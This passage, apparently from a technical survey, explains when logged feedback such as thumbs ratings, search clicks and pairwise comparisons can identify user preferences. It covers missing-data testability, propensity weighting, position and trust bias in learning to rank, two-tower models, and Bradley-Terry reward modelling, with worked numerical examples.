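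They conclude that assuming the data are missing at random is a sensible choice for the main analysis. But the evidence for it came from the vote, because the models' fit to the survey gave no reason to prefer one estimate over another. A chatbot company has no such vote to compare its estimates with, unless it collects new data.

The data can appear to distinguish between the worlds if the analyst adds further assumptions. Robins considers a model that, in its simplest form, makes the log-odds of rating equal to a baseline plus αY, where Y is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. World A has α = 0 and world B has α of about −0.98. Every other value of α fits the data equally well. If the analyst also assumes specific formulas for how satisfaction and the baseline depend on recorded features, one value of α will usually fit best. But that result comes from the formulas, and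 Robins objects that they generally aren't based on knowledge of the subject.

### Assumptions that data can refute

The equal-fit theorems leave open whether missing at random is true and whether worlds A and B are equally plausible. Some assumptions about missing data can also still be tested. Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, gives an example in which coarsening at random is testable. Each person sees a doctor once during some period, and the doctor records only whether a disease has begun. Coarsening at random then requires the time of the visit to be independent of the time of onset.

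Data can show that this assumption is false. If the time of the visit is independent of the time of onset, the share of people who come in the first half of the period and are already ill, multiplied by the share who come in the second half and are still well, can't exceed 1/16. If both shares were 40%, the product would be 0.16, so the assumption would be false. A product below 1/16 wouldn't show that the assumption was true, because visits that depend on the time of onset can also produce one. The theorem of Gill and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires every set of possible values to be observable, and a single visit reveals only whether onset came before or after it.

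Missing at random also becomes testable under a stricter definition. In the equal-fit theorems, missingness can depend on any values that are available for a given person. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, allow it to depend only on variables that have no missing values for anyone. They show that this version is testable whenever at least two variables have gaps. Suppose a company records the topic of every chat, but only some users leave a rating and only some answer an email survey. If the stricter assumption holds, then among coding users who left a rating, the share of thumbs-up should be the same for those who answered the survey and those who didn't. If it is 60% in one group and 43% in the other, the assumption is false.

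Even if the shares match, satisfied users may be less likely to rate. Mohan and Pearl prove that no test can detect a direct link between a value and its own absence when the claim has this form. They also warn about tests that can't fail. For example, if an analyst fills in the 720 missing ratings using the raters' 43% and then checks whether raters and non-raters are equally satisfied, the two groups will match because the analyst used the same percentage for both.

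Some testable consequences are harder to spot. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) discusses medical records with gaps in both smoking status and bronchitis diagnoses. Doctors may use a patient's recorded smoking status to decide whether to test for bronchitis, so a simple comparison of tested patients can't show whether bronchitis affected the recording of smoking status. Weighting each tested patient by one over the probability of a test makes the comparison valid. When both variables are yes-or-no, the observed data have eight free quantities and the model has seven, so the model imposes one restriction that the data could violate.

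### What each assumption would need

The following table applies these results to feedback on a chatbot. The middle column assumes that the company has only its ordinary log.

| Assumption | Can the log check it? | Extra data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Partly | The logging policy's probabilities, and random display of answers that it rarely shows |
| Correct propensity, given the recorded features | Yes | None in principle, but rare types of case need more data |
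| No unmeasured confounder | No | A record of the suspected factor, or random assignment |
| Rating doesn't depend on satisfaction | No | The opinions of a random sample of non-raters |
| No misclicks | No | A second report from the same users |
| The behaviour reflects the preference that matters | No | A separate measure of that preference |

Counting the logged ratings for each recorded type of case partly checks overlap. If a topic has 500 answers and no ratings, the chance of a rating is probably below about 0.6%, but the count can't show whether it is zero. A topic with plenty of ratings could include users whose version of the app has no rating button. If the company doesn't record the version, it won't notice that these users have no chance of rating.

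Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that overlap is even harder to achieve for text, since a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and answers. They suggest requiring it for the underlying features that affect preferences, such as topic and tone, rather than for exact wording. This requirement is weaker, but someone has to decide which features matter. If answers about work are always formal, the data can't show whether users would have preferred informal ones.

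It is easier to check whether the propensities are correct, because the log contains both the features and whether the user left a rating. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard checks. Calibration requires, for example, that about 30% of cases with an estimated propensity of 0.3 have ratings. Balance requires that the rated and unrated cases have similar features after weighting.

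One check can't replace the other. In their simulation with film ratings, a method designed for calibration had a slightly lower calibration error than one designed to reduce bias (0.221 against 0.225) but a larger bias (0.029 against 0.022). Passing both checks isn't enough either, because they only test propensities given the recorded features. In world B, 28% of users rate, so an estimated propensity of 0.28 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong for every user because each user's true chance of rating is either 0.2 or 0.4.

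An unmeasured confounder could explain such a difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. If the data don't record expertise, a reward model may predict that people in general like jargon. Recording expertise would remove this problem. It would not help if satisfaction itself affected whether people rate, since the data don't include non-raters' satisfaction. The company would have to find out what some of these people thought, for example by following up with a random sample.

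Misclicks are a further problem because, as the previous section showed, the same ratings imply different satisfaction rates under different error rates. Asking some users to confirm their ratings would help estimate how common misclicks are, as long as users don't repeat the same mistake when confirming.

The last assumption in the table is partly a choice about what to value. For coding answers, a company could compare thumbs-up ratings with whether the code worked. But someone must first decide that working code matters more than an answer the user enjoys reading.

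### Placebo tests and negative controls

Researchers can sometimes test an assumption indirectly by applying their method to a question whose answer they already know. In a placebo test of propensity weighting, the analyst takes a variable with no missing values, hides it for the unrated cases and checks whether the method recovers its true average.

For instance, a chatbot's log might record whether each user asked the same question again. Suppose 10% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users do so, whether or not they leave a rating. In both worlds, the 280 raters include 12 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied users who repeat their question. Weighting these 92 users by 1/0.28 gives an estimate of 329 repeated questions among all 1,000 users. The actual number in the full log would be 329 in world A but only 260 in world B. The method therefore passes the test only in world A, even though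 the two worlds have identical thumbs logs.

With a stronger assumption, the analyst can go further and estimate satisfaction. Mohan and Pearl describe a case in which people with certain incomes refuse to report them, but work experience is available for everyone. If experience is related to income but has no separate connection to whether people report it, the analyst can work out the distribution of incomes. The same reasoning applies to repeated questions. If s is the share of satisfied users, then in world B

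0.1s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.26

which gives s = 0.6, the correct answer. The raters supply the figures 0.1 and 0.5, so the calculation assumes that equally satisfied non-raters repeat their questions just as often. Heavy users might violate this by both rating more and repeating more. The placebo test could then fail even if 43% were the right satisfaction rate.

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero but a suspected confounder would still create a difference. Suppose a company finds that, within each topic, users who received long answers were 6 percentage points more likely to be satisfied. It worries that some users are easier to please and also tend to receive long answers. If all the users had rated an earlier answer, before the system chose the length of the current one, the company could compare those ratings, which the current answer's length can't have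 affected. If the users who later received long answers were already 5 points more likely to be satisfied, most of the apparent benefit of length probably comes from differences between the users.

Finding no difference in the earlier ratings would make confounding by lasting traits, such as being easy to please, less likely. It would be little evidence against a confounder that arose later. For example, a user with an urgent deadline may ask for a short answer and also be harder to satisfy, but only on that day. A small dataset may also miss a real difference, and two confounders could cancel out in the control but not in the comparison of interest. Cator and Mohan and Pearl likewise conclude that their own tests can refute an assumption but never verify it.

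### What double robustness protects against

A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, but this does not protect it against uncertain assumptions in general.

Take one type of answer. Let e be the true propensity for a rating and m the true share of satisfied users, and let ê and m̂ be the estimates of these two quantities. As before, y is 1 if the user is satisfied, and o is 1 if the user rates the answer. The estimator starts from the prediction and uses the ratings to correct it:

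Estimate for one answer = m̂ + o(y − m̂)/ê

If rating doesn't depend on satisfaction, the average of o(y − m̂) is e(m − m̂). Subtracting the true value m gives the bias:

Bias = m̂ + e(m − m̂)/ê − m = (e − ê)(m − m̂)/ê

With many types of answer, the overall bias is the mean of this expression over the types. It is zero if either ê = e or m̂ = m for every type. If both models are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of two small errors. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and 40% rate, but the models estimate 70% and 50%. The prediction alone is 10 points too low and IPS is 16 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 2 points too low.

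Now suppose that rating does depend on satisfaction, and let m₁ be the share of satisfied users among the raters. The average of o(y − m̂) is then e(m₁ − m̂), so the bias becomes

Bias = (e − ê)(m₁ − m̂)/ê + (m₁ − m)

Better models can reduce the first term. The second is the difference in satisfaction between raters and all users, and improving the models doesn't affect it because it contains neither ê nor m̂. In world B, 43% of raters (m₁) and 60% of all users (m) are satisfied. An analyst who correctly estimates m₁ and the 28% rating rate still gets an answer that is 17 points too low. Even a correct prediction of 60% for all users wouldn't help, because with ê = 0.28 the estimator would adjust it to 43%, since it treats the raters as typical.

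Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for recommender systems in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*. They express the remaining bias as a covariance between whether a rating is present and the part of the loss that the recorded features don't predict. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) also finds that hidden confounders bias both outcome predictions and IPS, and considers the problem especially serious when analysts estimate propensities under simplifying independence assumptions.

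In principle, both IPS and doubly robust estimation would work again if the propensity model included the hidden factor. *PUID* (Li, 2026) notes that this is infeasible without strong assumptions when the factor is completely missing from the data. It instead tries to estimate the strength of the hidden confounding by assuming that the confounding is weak wherever the recorded features predict well which items users interact with. This assumption may be a useful rule of thumb, but the log can't confirm it. Worlds A and B produce the same log, so any method that uses only the log must give the same estimate of hidden confounding for both, although world A has none.

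### Support from outside the data

An untestable assumption may still be well supported. The theorems concern the distribution of the observed data, but researchers often know a good deal about how the data arose. Mohan and Pearl illustrate this with a school study in which some students' weights are missing. Students may have accidentally lost their questionnaires, teenagers of certain ages may have refused to cooperate, or obese students may have been too embarrassed to answer. An analyst can't tell embarrassment from accident by looking only at the weights, but a teacher who watched the students fill in the questionnaires might be able to.

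Gill and colleagues make a similar point in defence of coarsening at random. An analyst who can use subject knowledge to argue for the assumption also knows something about how the data became incomplete, and can use that to choose a better estimation method.

The strongest support comes from a process researchers control. Suppose a chatbot asks a random 28% of users for a rating and nobody else can leave one. If everyone who is asked responds honestly, world A is the right account of the log. World B would require the random number generator to select dissatisfied users more often, and engineers can inspect the code to rule that out. If the thumbs buttons are always visible and optional, world A has no such support, even with the same 280 ratings. World B may then be more plausible, since people annoyed with an answer have a reason to complain.

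Understanding one step in the process doesn't guarantee understanding the next. A company that randomises which answer each user sees can be confident that no hidden factor influenced the choice of answer, but it still doesn't know why only some users rated it.

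## When can clicks reveal what users prefer?

A search engine may show the same web page first to one user and third to another. If the page gets fewer clicks in third place and the users are otherwise similar, the difference must come from the position. Researchers who study search ranking use such comparisons to separate what users like from what they notice. Their field has the most developed theory of when feedback can reveal preferences, including proofs of what certain methods can't recover from clicks.

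### Position bias and trust bias

Users look at the top results more often than at those further down, so a page can collect more clicks just because of where it appears. This is position bias. The standard account of it, the position-based model, assumes that a user clicks a result exactly when they examine it and find it relevant. Let R be the page's relevance, meaning the probability that someone making this query would want it, and let θₖ be the probability that users examine position k. Then

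P(click) = θₖ × R

Like the click model, ImplicitRM treats feedback as the product of two hidden quantities, but in the click model one depends only on the position and the other only on the query and the page. Weighting each click by 1/θₖ, as in IPS, gives R on average. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, point out that the proof of this needs at least three premises: the click model is true, the analyst knows every θₖ, and no θₖ is zero.

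Trust bias violates the first premise. People who trust a search engine click on some top results that aren't relevant, because they assume the engine had a reason to put them there. Let ε⁺ₖ be the probability that a user who examines a relevant result at position k takes it to be relevant, and let ε⁻ₖ be the same probability for an irrelevant result. Then

P(click) = θₖ[ε⁺ₖR + ε⁻ₖ(1 − R)] = αₖR + βₖ

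with αₖ = θₖ(ε⁺ₖ − ε⁻ₖ) and βₖ = θₖε⁻ₖ. This is called an affine model because the click probability is a straight line in R that doesn't have to pass through zero. The constant βₖ is the click rate that a completely irrelevant page would get at position k.

In the following hypothetical example, the page in second place is the more relevant one.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of examination, θ | 1 | 0.5 |
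| ε⁺ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ε⁻ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| α | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| True relevance of the page | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Click rate divided by θ (IPS) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Click rate minus β, divided by α | 0.2 | 0.5 |

IPS ranks the wrong page higher, and no other weights would fix this for all pages. An irrelevant page gets a click rate of 0.5 in first place and 0.05 in second, so second-place clicks would have to count ten times as much for the page to score the same in both places. A page that everyone wants gets 0.9 and 0.45, so they would have to count only twice as much. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that IPS can't correct for trust bias in general. Their result also covers an earlier weighting method that Agarwal and colleagues designed for trust bias, even though that method had improved rankings in email search. The estimator that Vardasbi and colleagues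 propose subtracts β before dividing by α, as in the last row of the table.

### Errors in the correction

Let cᵢ be 1 if the user clicks the page the i-th time it appears and 0 if not, and let α̂ and β̂ be the analyst's estimates for the position it appears in. The corrected estimate over N appearances is

Estimated R = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − β̂)/α̂

Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives its bias. For a page that always appears in the same position, it is

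Bias = [(α − α̂)R + β − β̂] / α̂

Suppose there is no trust bias (β = β̂ = 0) and the analyst assumes α = 0.25 when it is 0.5. The bias is then 0.25R/0.25 = R, so the estimate is twice the true relevance. If the analyst makes the same mistake at every position, the ranking doesn't change. But if the mistake affects only third place, a page there with a relevance of 0.4 is estimated at 0.8 and ranks above a first-place page with a relevance of 0.7. The analyst would notice the error if some third-place page had a relevance above 0.5, because its estimate would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

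A mistake in β instead shifts the estimated relevance of every page at a position by the same amount. If α is 0.5 and the analyst overlooks a β of 0.1, each estimate is 0.2 too high.

Practitioners also introduce bias on purpose. Dividing by a very small α̂ makes the estimate unstable, so they usually set a minimum for α̂, a practice called clipping. Suppose users examine a position 2% of the time, and a page there has a relevance of 0.5. Each click should count 50 times, but with a minimum of 0.1 it counts only 10 times, and the average estimate falls to 0.1. After 100 appearances, the typical error is about 0.41 with clipping and 0.50 without it. After 1,000 appearances, it is still about 0.40 with clipping but only 0.16 without it. Some versions lower the minimum as data accumulate so that the bias shrinks.

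Oosterhuis is surprised that most papers in the field emphasise a proof that their method is unbiased, then test a clipped version of the method that the proof doesn't cover. He suggests calling the field "debiased" or "click-based" learning to rank instead of "unbiased" learning to rank.

### Behaviour that averaging can't correct

Subtracting β handles trust bias, but Oosterhuis proves that some other kinds of behaviour have no suitable formula within a broad class of estimators. These estimators give each appearance of an item a number, which may depend on how the item appeared and whether the user clicked it, and then average the numbers. Let f₁ be the number for a click and f₀ the number for no click. In IPS, f₁ is 1/θₖ and f₀ is 0.

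Take an item that always appears in the same way, and let P be its click probability. The average of the estimate is

P × f₁ + (1 − P) × f₀ = f₀ + P(f₁ − f₀)

If the estimator is unbiased, this equals R. Solving for P gives

P = (R − f₀)/(f₁ − f₀)

which is αR + β with α = 1/(f₁ − f₀) and β = −f₀/(f₁ − f₀). The analyst has to choose f₁ and f₀ without knowing R, so α and β can't depend on R either. The click probability must therefore be a straight line in relevance. More data won't help if it isn't, because an estimator of this kind is consistent only if it is unbiased.

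If an item appears in several ways, the estimate only has to equal R on average across them, which leaves a narrow exception to the straight-line requirement. Suppose an item appears equally often in two formats, with click probabilities R² and R − R². Counting every click twice gives R² + R − R² = R, although neither click probability is a straight-line function of R. Real users are unlikely to produce such a cancellation. Oosterhuis also shows that an analyst who can't control the logging policy needs a straight-line relationship for every way of displaying an item, since some items may appear in only one.

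His counterexample is a model from economics named after Plackett and Luce. Users look at everything on the page and choose one item, with probabilities proportional to relevance. If S is the total relevance of the other items, then

P(click) = R/(R + S)

When S = 0.01, items with relevance 0.01, 0.1 and 1 have click rates of 50%, 91% and 99%. A linear correction that gives the right relevance for the first and last items gives 0.84 for the middle one instead of 0.1.

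Competition between results doesn't always cause this problem. If users read from the top and stop at their first click, an item's click probability is its relevance multiplied by the chance that the user clicked nothing above it. That chance depends on other items but not on the item itself, so click probability is still a linear function of the item's relevance.

The limit in the Plackett-Luce example comes from averaging, not from missing information in the log. Under that model, the click rates of two items in the same list have the same ratio as their relevances, so the log identifies their relative relevance. An analyst could use this by fitting a complete model of users' choices. But such a method is consistent only if, with unlimited data, the true relevances fit better than any others, and Oosterhuis finds no general way to verify this for complex models.

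He also gives an example of a proof whose premises assume the problem away. *Unbiased LambdaMART*, a 2019 method by Hu and colleagues, assumes that at each position the click probability is t⁺R and the probability of no click is t⁻(1 − R), for two constants t⁺ and t⁻. The two probabilities must add up to 1:

t⁺R + t⁻(1 − R) = 1

If pages with different relevances appear at the same position, this can hold for all of them only when t⁺ and t⁻ are both 1. The click rate then equals the relevance, so there is no bias to correct. Hu and colleagues report better rankings in practice, but the guarantee can't explain the improvement.

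### Linking positions

Even if the position-based model is right, θₖ still has to be estimated. Joachims and colleagues proposed a randomised experiment for this, but many later methods estimate θₖ from the same clicks they use to estimate relevance. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) does this with two models. The ranking model weights clicks by one over the estimated chance of examination, and the examination model weights them by one over the estimated relevance. Each correction is unbiased if the other model is right. To show that training makes both models right, Ai and colleagues assume that examination, relevance and estimated relevance are independent, although a good ranker's estimates should follow relevance closely.

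Oosterhuis constructs a small example in which clicks can't settle the matter. A search engine shows four pages in two orders, A-B-C-D and B-A-D-C, and we know every click rate exactly:

| Position | First order | Click rate | Second order | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | B | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.64 | A | 0.72 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.20 |
| 4 | D | 0.05 | C | 0.10 |

If everyone examines first place, A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and users examine second place 80% of the time. C must be twice as relevant as D, but the clicks don't determine their actual values. If users examine third place 80% of the time and fourth place 20%, C has a relevance of 0.5 and is worse than A and B. If they examine those places 40% and 10% of the time, C has a relevance of 1 and is the best page.

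*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition. It uses a graph in which each position is a point, and two positions are linked if the same page, or another with identical features for its query, has appeared in both. Under the position-based model, the clicks identify relevance up to a common scaling factor if and only if the links connect all the positions, directly or indirectly.

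To see why, suppose that the true values R and θ predict the same click rates as some other values R′ and θ′. If a page has appeared in positions 1 and 2, then Rθ₁ = R′θ′₁ and Rθ₂ = R′θ′₂, so

θ′₁/θ₁ = θ′₂/θ₂ = R/R′

The alternative values must therefore change both examination probabilities by the same factor. This factor carries over from link to link, so in a connected graph it applies everywhere and doesn't affect the ranking. If the graph is in two pieces, we can double all the relevances in one piece and halve its examination probabilities without changing any click rate, as long as the results are valid probabilities. In Oosterhuis's example, A and B link the first two positions and C and D link the last two, but nothing connects the two pairs. Showing C in second place often enough to measure its click rate would connect them.

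The theorem treats other influences on clicks, such as the type of result, the same way it treats position. Each combination of these circumstances is a point in the graph. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no two pages ever appear in the same circumstances. A model could then rate all pages as perfectly relevant and attribute every difference in clicks to the circumstances. ImplicitRM has this problem because it lets users' inclination to act differ for every answer.

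In a simulation with 10,000 documents and 1,150 queries, Chen and colleagues generated clicks from the position-based model but left the ten positions in two unconnected groups. They measured the correlation between estimated and true relevance before and after adding data that linked the groups.

| Method | Two groups | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.521 | |
| Ai and colleagues' method | 0.707 | 1.000 |
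| Regression-EM | 0.580 | 0.980 |
| Two-tower model | 0.830 | 1.000 |

With two groups, all three correction methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly (mean squared error below 10⁻⁸) but got the relevances wrong in different ways. Regression-EM uses the same formula as ImplicitRM to divide unclicked results between the possible explanations. It works well here once the positions are linked, so the formula can work when the data and the model's restrictions determine the answer.

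Chen and colleagues also tried connecting the groups by assuming that two positions had the same chance of examination. All three methods then reached a correlation of 0.975. The error this assumption introduces depends on how much the two positions' actual chances differ, which is unknown without a link between the groups.

Links also make the position-based model partly testable. In Oosterhuis's example, moving from first to second place lowers the click rates of both A and B by 20%. If the percentages had differed, the model would have been wrong. But equal percentages don't prove that R measures relevance. If users click on pages because of their catchy titles, R measures how catchy the titles are, and the percentages can still be equal because each title moves with its page.

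Chen and colleagues don't extend their theorem to trust bias, but a short calculation shows that clicks determine relevance less fully in that case. If we replace every R by aR + b, subtract αb/a from each β, and divide each α by a, no click rate changes. Even a log with every page in every position therefore fixes relevance only up to a scale and a starting point. That is enough to rank pages if a is positive, but not to know how many users want a page. Linking two positions also requires at least two pages of different relevance that appear in both.

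### Two-tower models

Many companies use two-tower models, which consist of two neural networks. One scores a page's relevance from its content, and the other scores the effect of its position and circumstances, such as the user's device. The model adds the scores to predict clicks during training, and the company ranks pages by the relevance score alone. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse when this separation works. If bₖ is the score for position k and g is the page's relevance score, then

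P(click) = 1/(1 + exp(−(bₖ + g)))

In the two-tower model, moving a page down multiplies its odds of a click by a constant, whereas in the position-based model it multiplies the probability. Suppose two pages have click rates of 80% and 20% in first place. If second place halves the probabilities, the rates become 40% and 10%. If it halves the odds, they become 67% and 11%. A company that has shown both pages in both places can therefore check which model fits better. Under the two-tower model, the second-place click rate is not a straight-line function of the first-place rate, so no averaging estimator could recover the first-place rate from second-place clicks alone, but a fitted two-tower model can.

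The two scores are ambiguous in much the same way as before. If a page appears only in second place, adding 1 to b₂ and subtracting 1 from the page's relevance score g leaves the prediction unchanged. If the page also appears in first place, any change in g must be offset by an equal and opposite change in both b₁ and b₂. When pages that appear in more than one position connect all the positions, the only remaining ambiguity is a shift common to every position's score, which the analyst can remove by setting b₁ to zero.

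Hager and colleagues prove that showing similar pages in two positions can sometimes replace showing the same page in both. Suppose the relevance network calculates g from a page's recorded features, such as its length and how often it contains the search terms. If pages with nearly the same features appear in two positions, and relevance changes smoothly with the features, the shifts for the two positions must be nearly equal. If a relevance score can change by at most L per unit of distance between features, the two shifts differ by at most 2L times the distance between the pages. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.2. Small differences can add up along a chain of positions.

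The smoothness premise, which replaces the experiment of moving a page, can fail, for example when two versions of a page have almost identical features but one is out of date. Recording more features would help distinguish them but would also make close matches between positions rarer. A less flexible network makes the premise easier to satisfy, but a network that is too simple may not describe relevance correctly.

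### How the logging policy can amplify errors

Researchers had noticed that two-tower models rank worse when they learn from clicks collected on a better search engine. One explanation was that a good engine puts relevant pages at the top, so position and relevance become correlated. Hager and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the model takes both position and page features into account. They prove that if the model can represent users' true click probabilities and the data identify its scores, the logging policy (the ranking system that collected the clicks) has no effect on the estimates, given enough data. If the model can't represent those probabilities, the policy can add to the bias.

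A simple example with the position-based model shows why. Suppose page A has a relevance of 0.8 and page B of 0.4, and users examine second place half of the time. A model with a separate relevance for each page finds the right answer whichever page usually comes first, because A's click rate is 0.8 in first place and 0.4 in second. Now suppose the model wrongly treats the two pages as equally relevant. It can then estimate examination only by comparing the total click rates of the two positions:

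| How often A comes first | Click rate, first place | Click rate, second place | Estimated examination of second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With a random order, the mistake about relevance does not distort the examination estimate. As the engine puts A first more often, the model attributes more of A's popularity to its position. In the 90% case, weighting by the estimated examination rate would make a page that always appears second look about 1.7 times as relevant as it is.

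Hager and colleagues tested their theory on MSLR30K, a Bing dataset with 31,531 queries and 136 features for each page. They kept up to 25 pages per query and simulated a million search sessions for training. Clicks followed the two-tower model, with a true position score of −ln k at position k. They trained a ranker on all the relevance labels to simulate a strong logging policy, then replaced its ranking with a random one in a chosen share of sessions. They repeated each simulation three times.

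When the relevance network matched the simulated users, the models recovered the true position scores under the strongest policy. Models that used features needed no random rankings to do this, but a model with a separate score for each page needed some. Hager and colleagues then introduced error in three ways: fitting a linear model to non-linear relevance, hiding 36 of the 136 features from the model but not from the policy, and using a policy that sorted pages directly by experts' labels. In each case the position scores were somewhat wrong even with fully random rankings, and the bias grew as the rankings became less random. A policy that put the worst pages first caused just as much bias, so the problem isn't specific to good rankings.

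The experiment with experts' labels also casts doubt on some earlier simulations. The recorded features can't fully predict those labels, so a policy that sorts by the labels uses information the model lacks. When Hager and colleagues replaced that policy with one trained on the features, ranking quality declined much less.

The proposed remedy for the amplification is to weight each observation by the inverse of the probability that the policy shows that page in that position. This makes the data resemble a log in which every page appears equally often in every position. In the two-page example, weighting would restore the estimate of 0.50 in the 90% case, but not in the 100% case, where A never appears second. In the simulations, weighting also helped only when some rankings were random. The weighted estimates then no longer depended on how random the logging policy was, although a small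 bias from the wrong model remained.

All three errors concerned the pages' relevance or the information behind the rankings. The simulated users always combined position and relevance as the two-tower model assumes. Hager and colleagues leave other behaviour to future work, though their proof covers it in principle because it applies to any systematic error in predicted clicks.

### Do richer user models solve the problem?

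If simple user models are wrong, a natural response is to make them more realistic. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, start from an observation about the Chinese search engine Baidu. About two-thirds of the sessions with clicks had exactly one, and only about 1.2% had more than two. Users probably stop once they are satisfied, leaving other relevant results unclicked. Yu and colleagues therefore drop the premise that people click every relevant result they examine, and add a third factor:

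P(click on a page) = P(examined) × P(relevant) × P(the query gets a click)

Yu and colleagues weight clicks by one over the first and third factors and prove that the result is unbiased, treating the third factor as independent of the others. But they also assume that a list with more relevant results is more likely to get a click, so a page's own relevance affects the third factor. Oosterhuis's theorem requires that the correction not depend on the relevance it is meant to reveal. The new model doesn't describe stopping either, because if a query is going to get a click, users in the model click every relevant result they examine.

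The third factor is also hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues calculate it from the positions of the clicks in a session and the relevance scores of a preliminary ranking model. Their training data leave out sessions without clicks, so the method can't learn how often a query gets no clicks. It learns only how to weight different patterns of clicks. The method did slightly better than its competitors on Baidu's data, so those weights may be useful, but the proof doesn't establish that they are correct.

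Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, address the entanglement of position and relevance. They argue that a good search engine makes top positions look more heavily examined than they are, because the pages there would attract more clicks anywhere. Their remedy is a standard tool of causal inference called backdoor adjustment. If x stands for a page's features, the adjusted chance of examining position k is

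Σₓ P(examined | x, k) × P(x)

The sum uses the overall mix of pages, P(x), instead of the mix the engine usually puts in position k. The method first trains a network to reproduce the engine's scores from the page features. It then freezes this network, learns the effect of position from clicks, and averages the predicted examination rates over all pages.

This relaxes the premise that position is unrelated to relevance, but the recorded features must now capture everything that links the two. An undocumented business rule that promotes certain pages could violate this requirement. The method also has to predict how users would examine a page in positions where it may never have appeared. In Luo and colleagues' causal diagram, examination depends only on position, so P(examined | x, k) is the same for every page and the adjustment changes nothing. The overestimation must instead come from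 inferring examination from clicks, which brings back the problem of separating examination from relevance. Hager and colleagues also find inflated estimates for top positions in some conditions, but trace them to errors in the model.

Adding circumstances to a user model can also break the links needed to identify it. Chen and colleagues checked TianGong-ST, a large log of real search sessions. When their model let only position influence examination, all positions were connected, apparently because the engine had shown results for some repeated queries in different orders. When they added every result type in the data, the graph's 20,704 points split into 2,900 separate pieces. In simulations on two other datasets, about 20 types of context were enough to disconnect one graph and about 200 to disconnect the other. A more realistic user model therefore requires a log with more variation,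 or further assumptions about which circumstances have the same effect.

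## Does asking people to compare two answers avoid the problem?

If a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and requires everyone to pick one, the developer no longer has to guess why a user didn't copy or click anything. Each case produces a label, and people who rarely react to anything count as much as those who react to everything. Influences that affect both answers equally, such as the user's mood, also tend to cancel out. But the developer still needs a model of how people choose, and the results still depend on who chooses.

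### What the Bradley-Terry model identifies

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the reward, or score, of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the rewards gives

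r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln[P/(1 − P)]

so if 75% of people choose A, its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose two answers to a coding question have rewards of 3 and 2, and two answers to a medical question have rewards of −4 and −5. People will choose the better answer 73% of the time in both cases. The data therefore determine the rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. This doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best. However, we can't tell from comparisons whether either answer was good, or whether users are happier with coding answers than with medical ones. Comparisons therefore can't replace ratings for estimating the share of answers that satisfy users.

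### Three assumptions about who compares what

The formula turns choice frequencies into rewards, but the frequencies in a dataset may differ from the ones the developer wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three assumptions under which the two are the same. Let L(x; A, B) be a person's potential choice between answers A and B to prompt x, equal to 1 if they would choose A and 0 if they would choose B.

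Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned that prompt and pair. It could fail if the choice also depended on something outside the text, such as which answer finished loading first. Unconfoundedness means that people's potential choices are independent of the prompts and answers they see. Positivity is the overlap condition, applied to every combination of prompt and answers. Together, they imply

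Average of L(x; A, B) over everyone = average of L(x; A, B) over those who saw x, A and B = average recorded choice for x, A and B

The first step uses unconfoundedness, and positivity ensures that there are people to average over. The second step uses consistency. The recorded frequency then equals the frequency in the whole population, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this frequency into a difference in rewards.

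Chatbot users normally write their own prompts, which can violate unconfoundedness. The hypothetical numbers below show how large the bias could be in the earlier example of medical experts who like technical answers.

| | Experts | Other users | Combined preference for the technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the technical answer | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of all users | 10% | 90% | 26% |
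| Share of those who ask the question | 90% | 10% | 74% |

In the log, 74% of choices go to the technical answer, which gives a reward difference of +1.05. Among all users, the difference would be −1.05. Randomising the two answers wouldn't help, because the bias comes from who asked the question.

If the same mixture of people will keep asking the question, 74% is the right figure for them. The figure is misleading only when the reward model applies it to questions from everyone else. Recording expertise solves this problem only if both groups have some chance of seeing each kind of prompt and answer.

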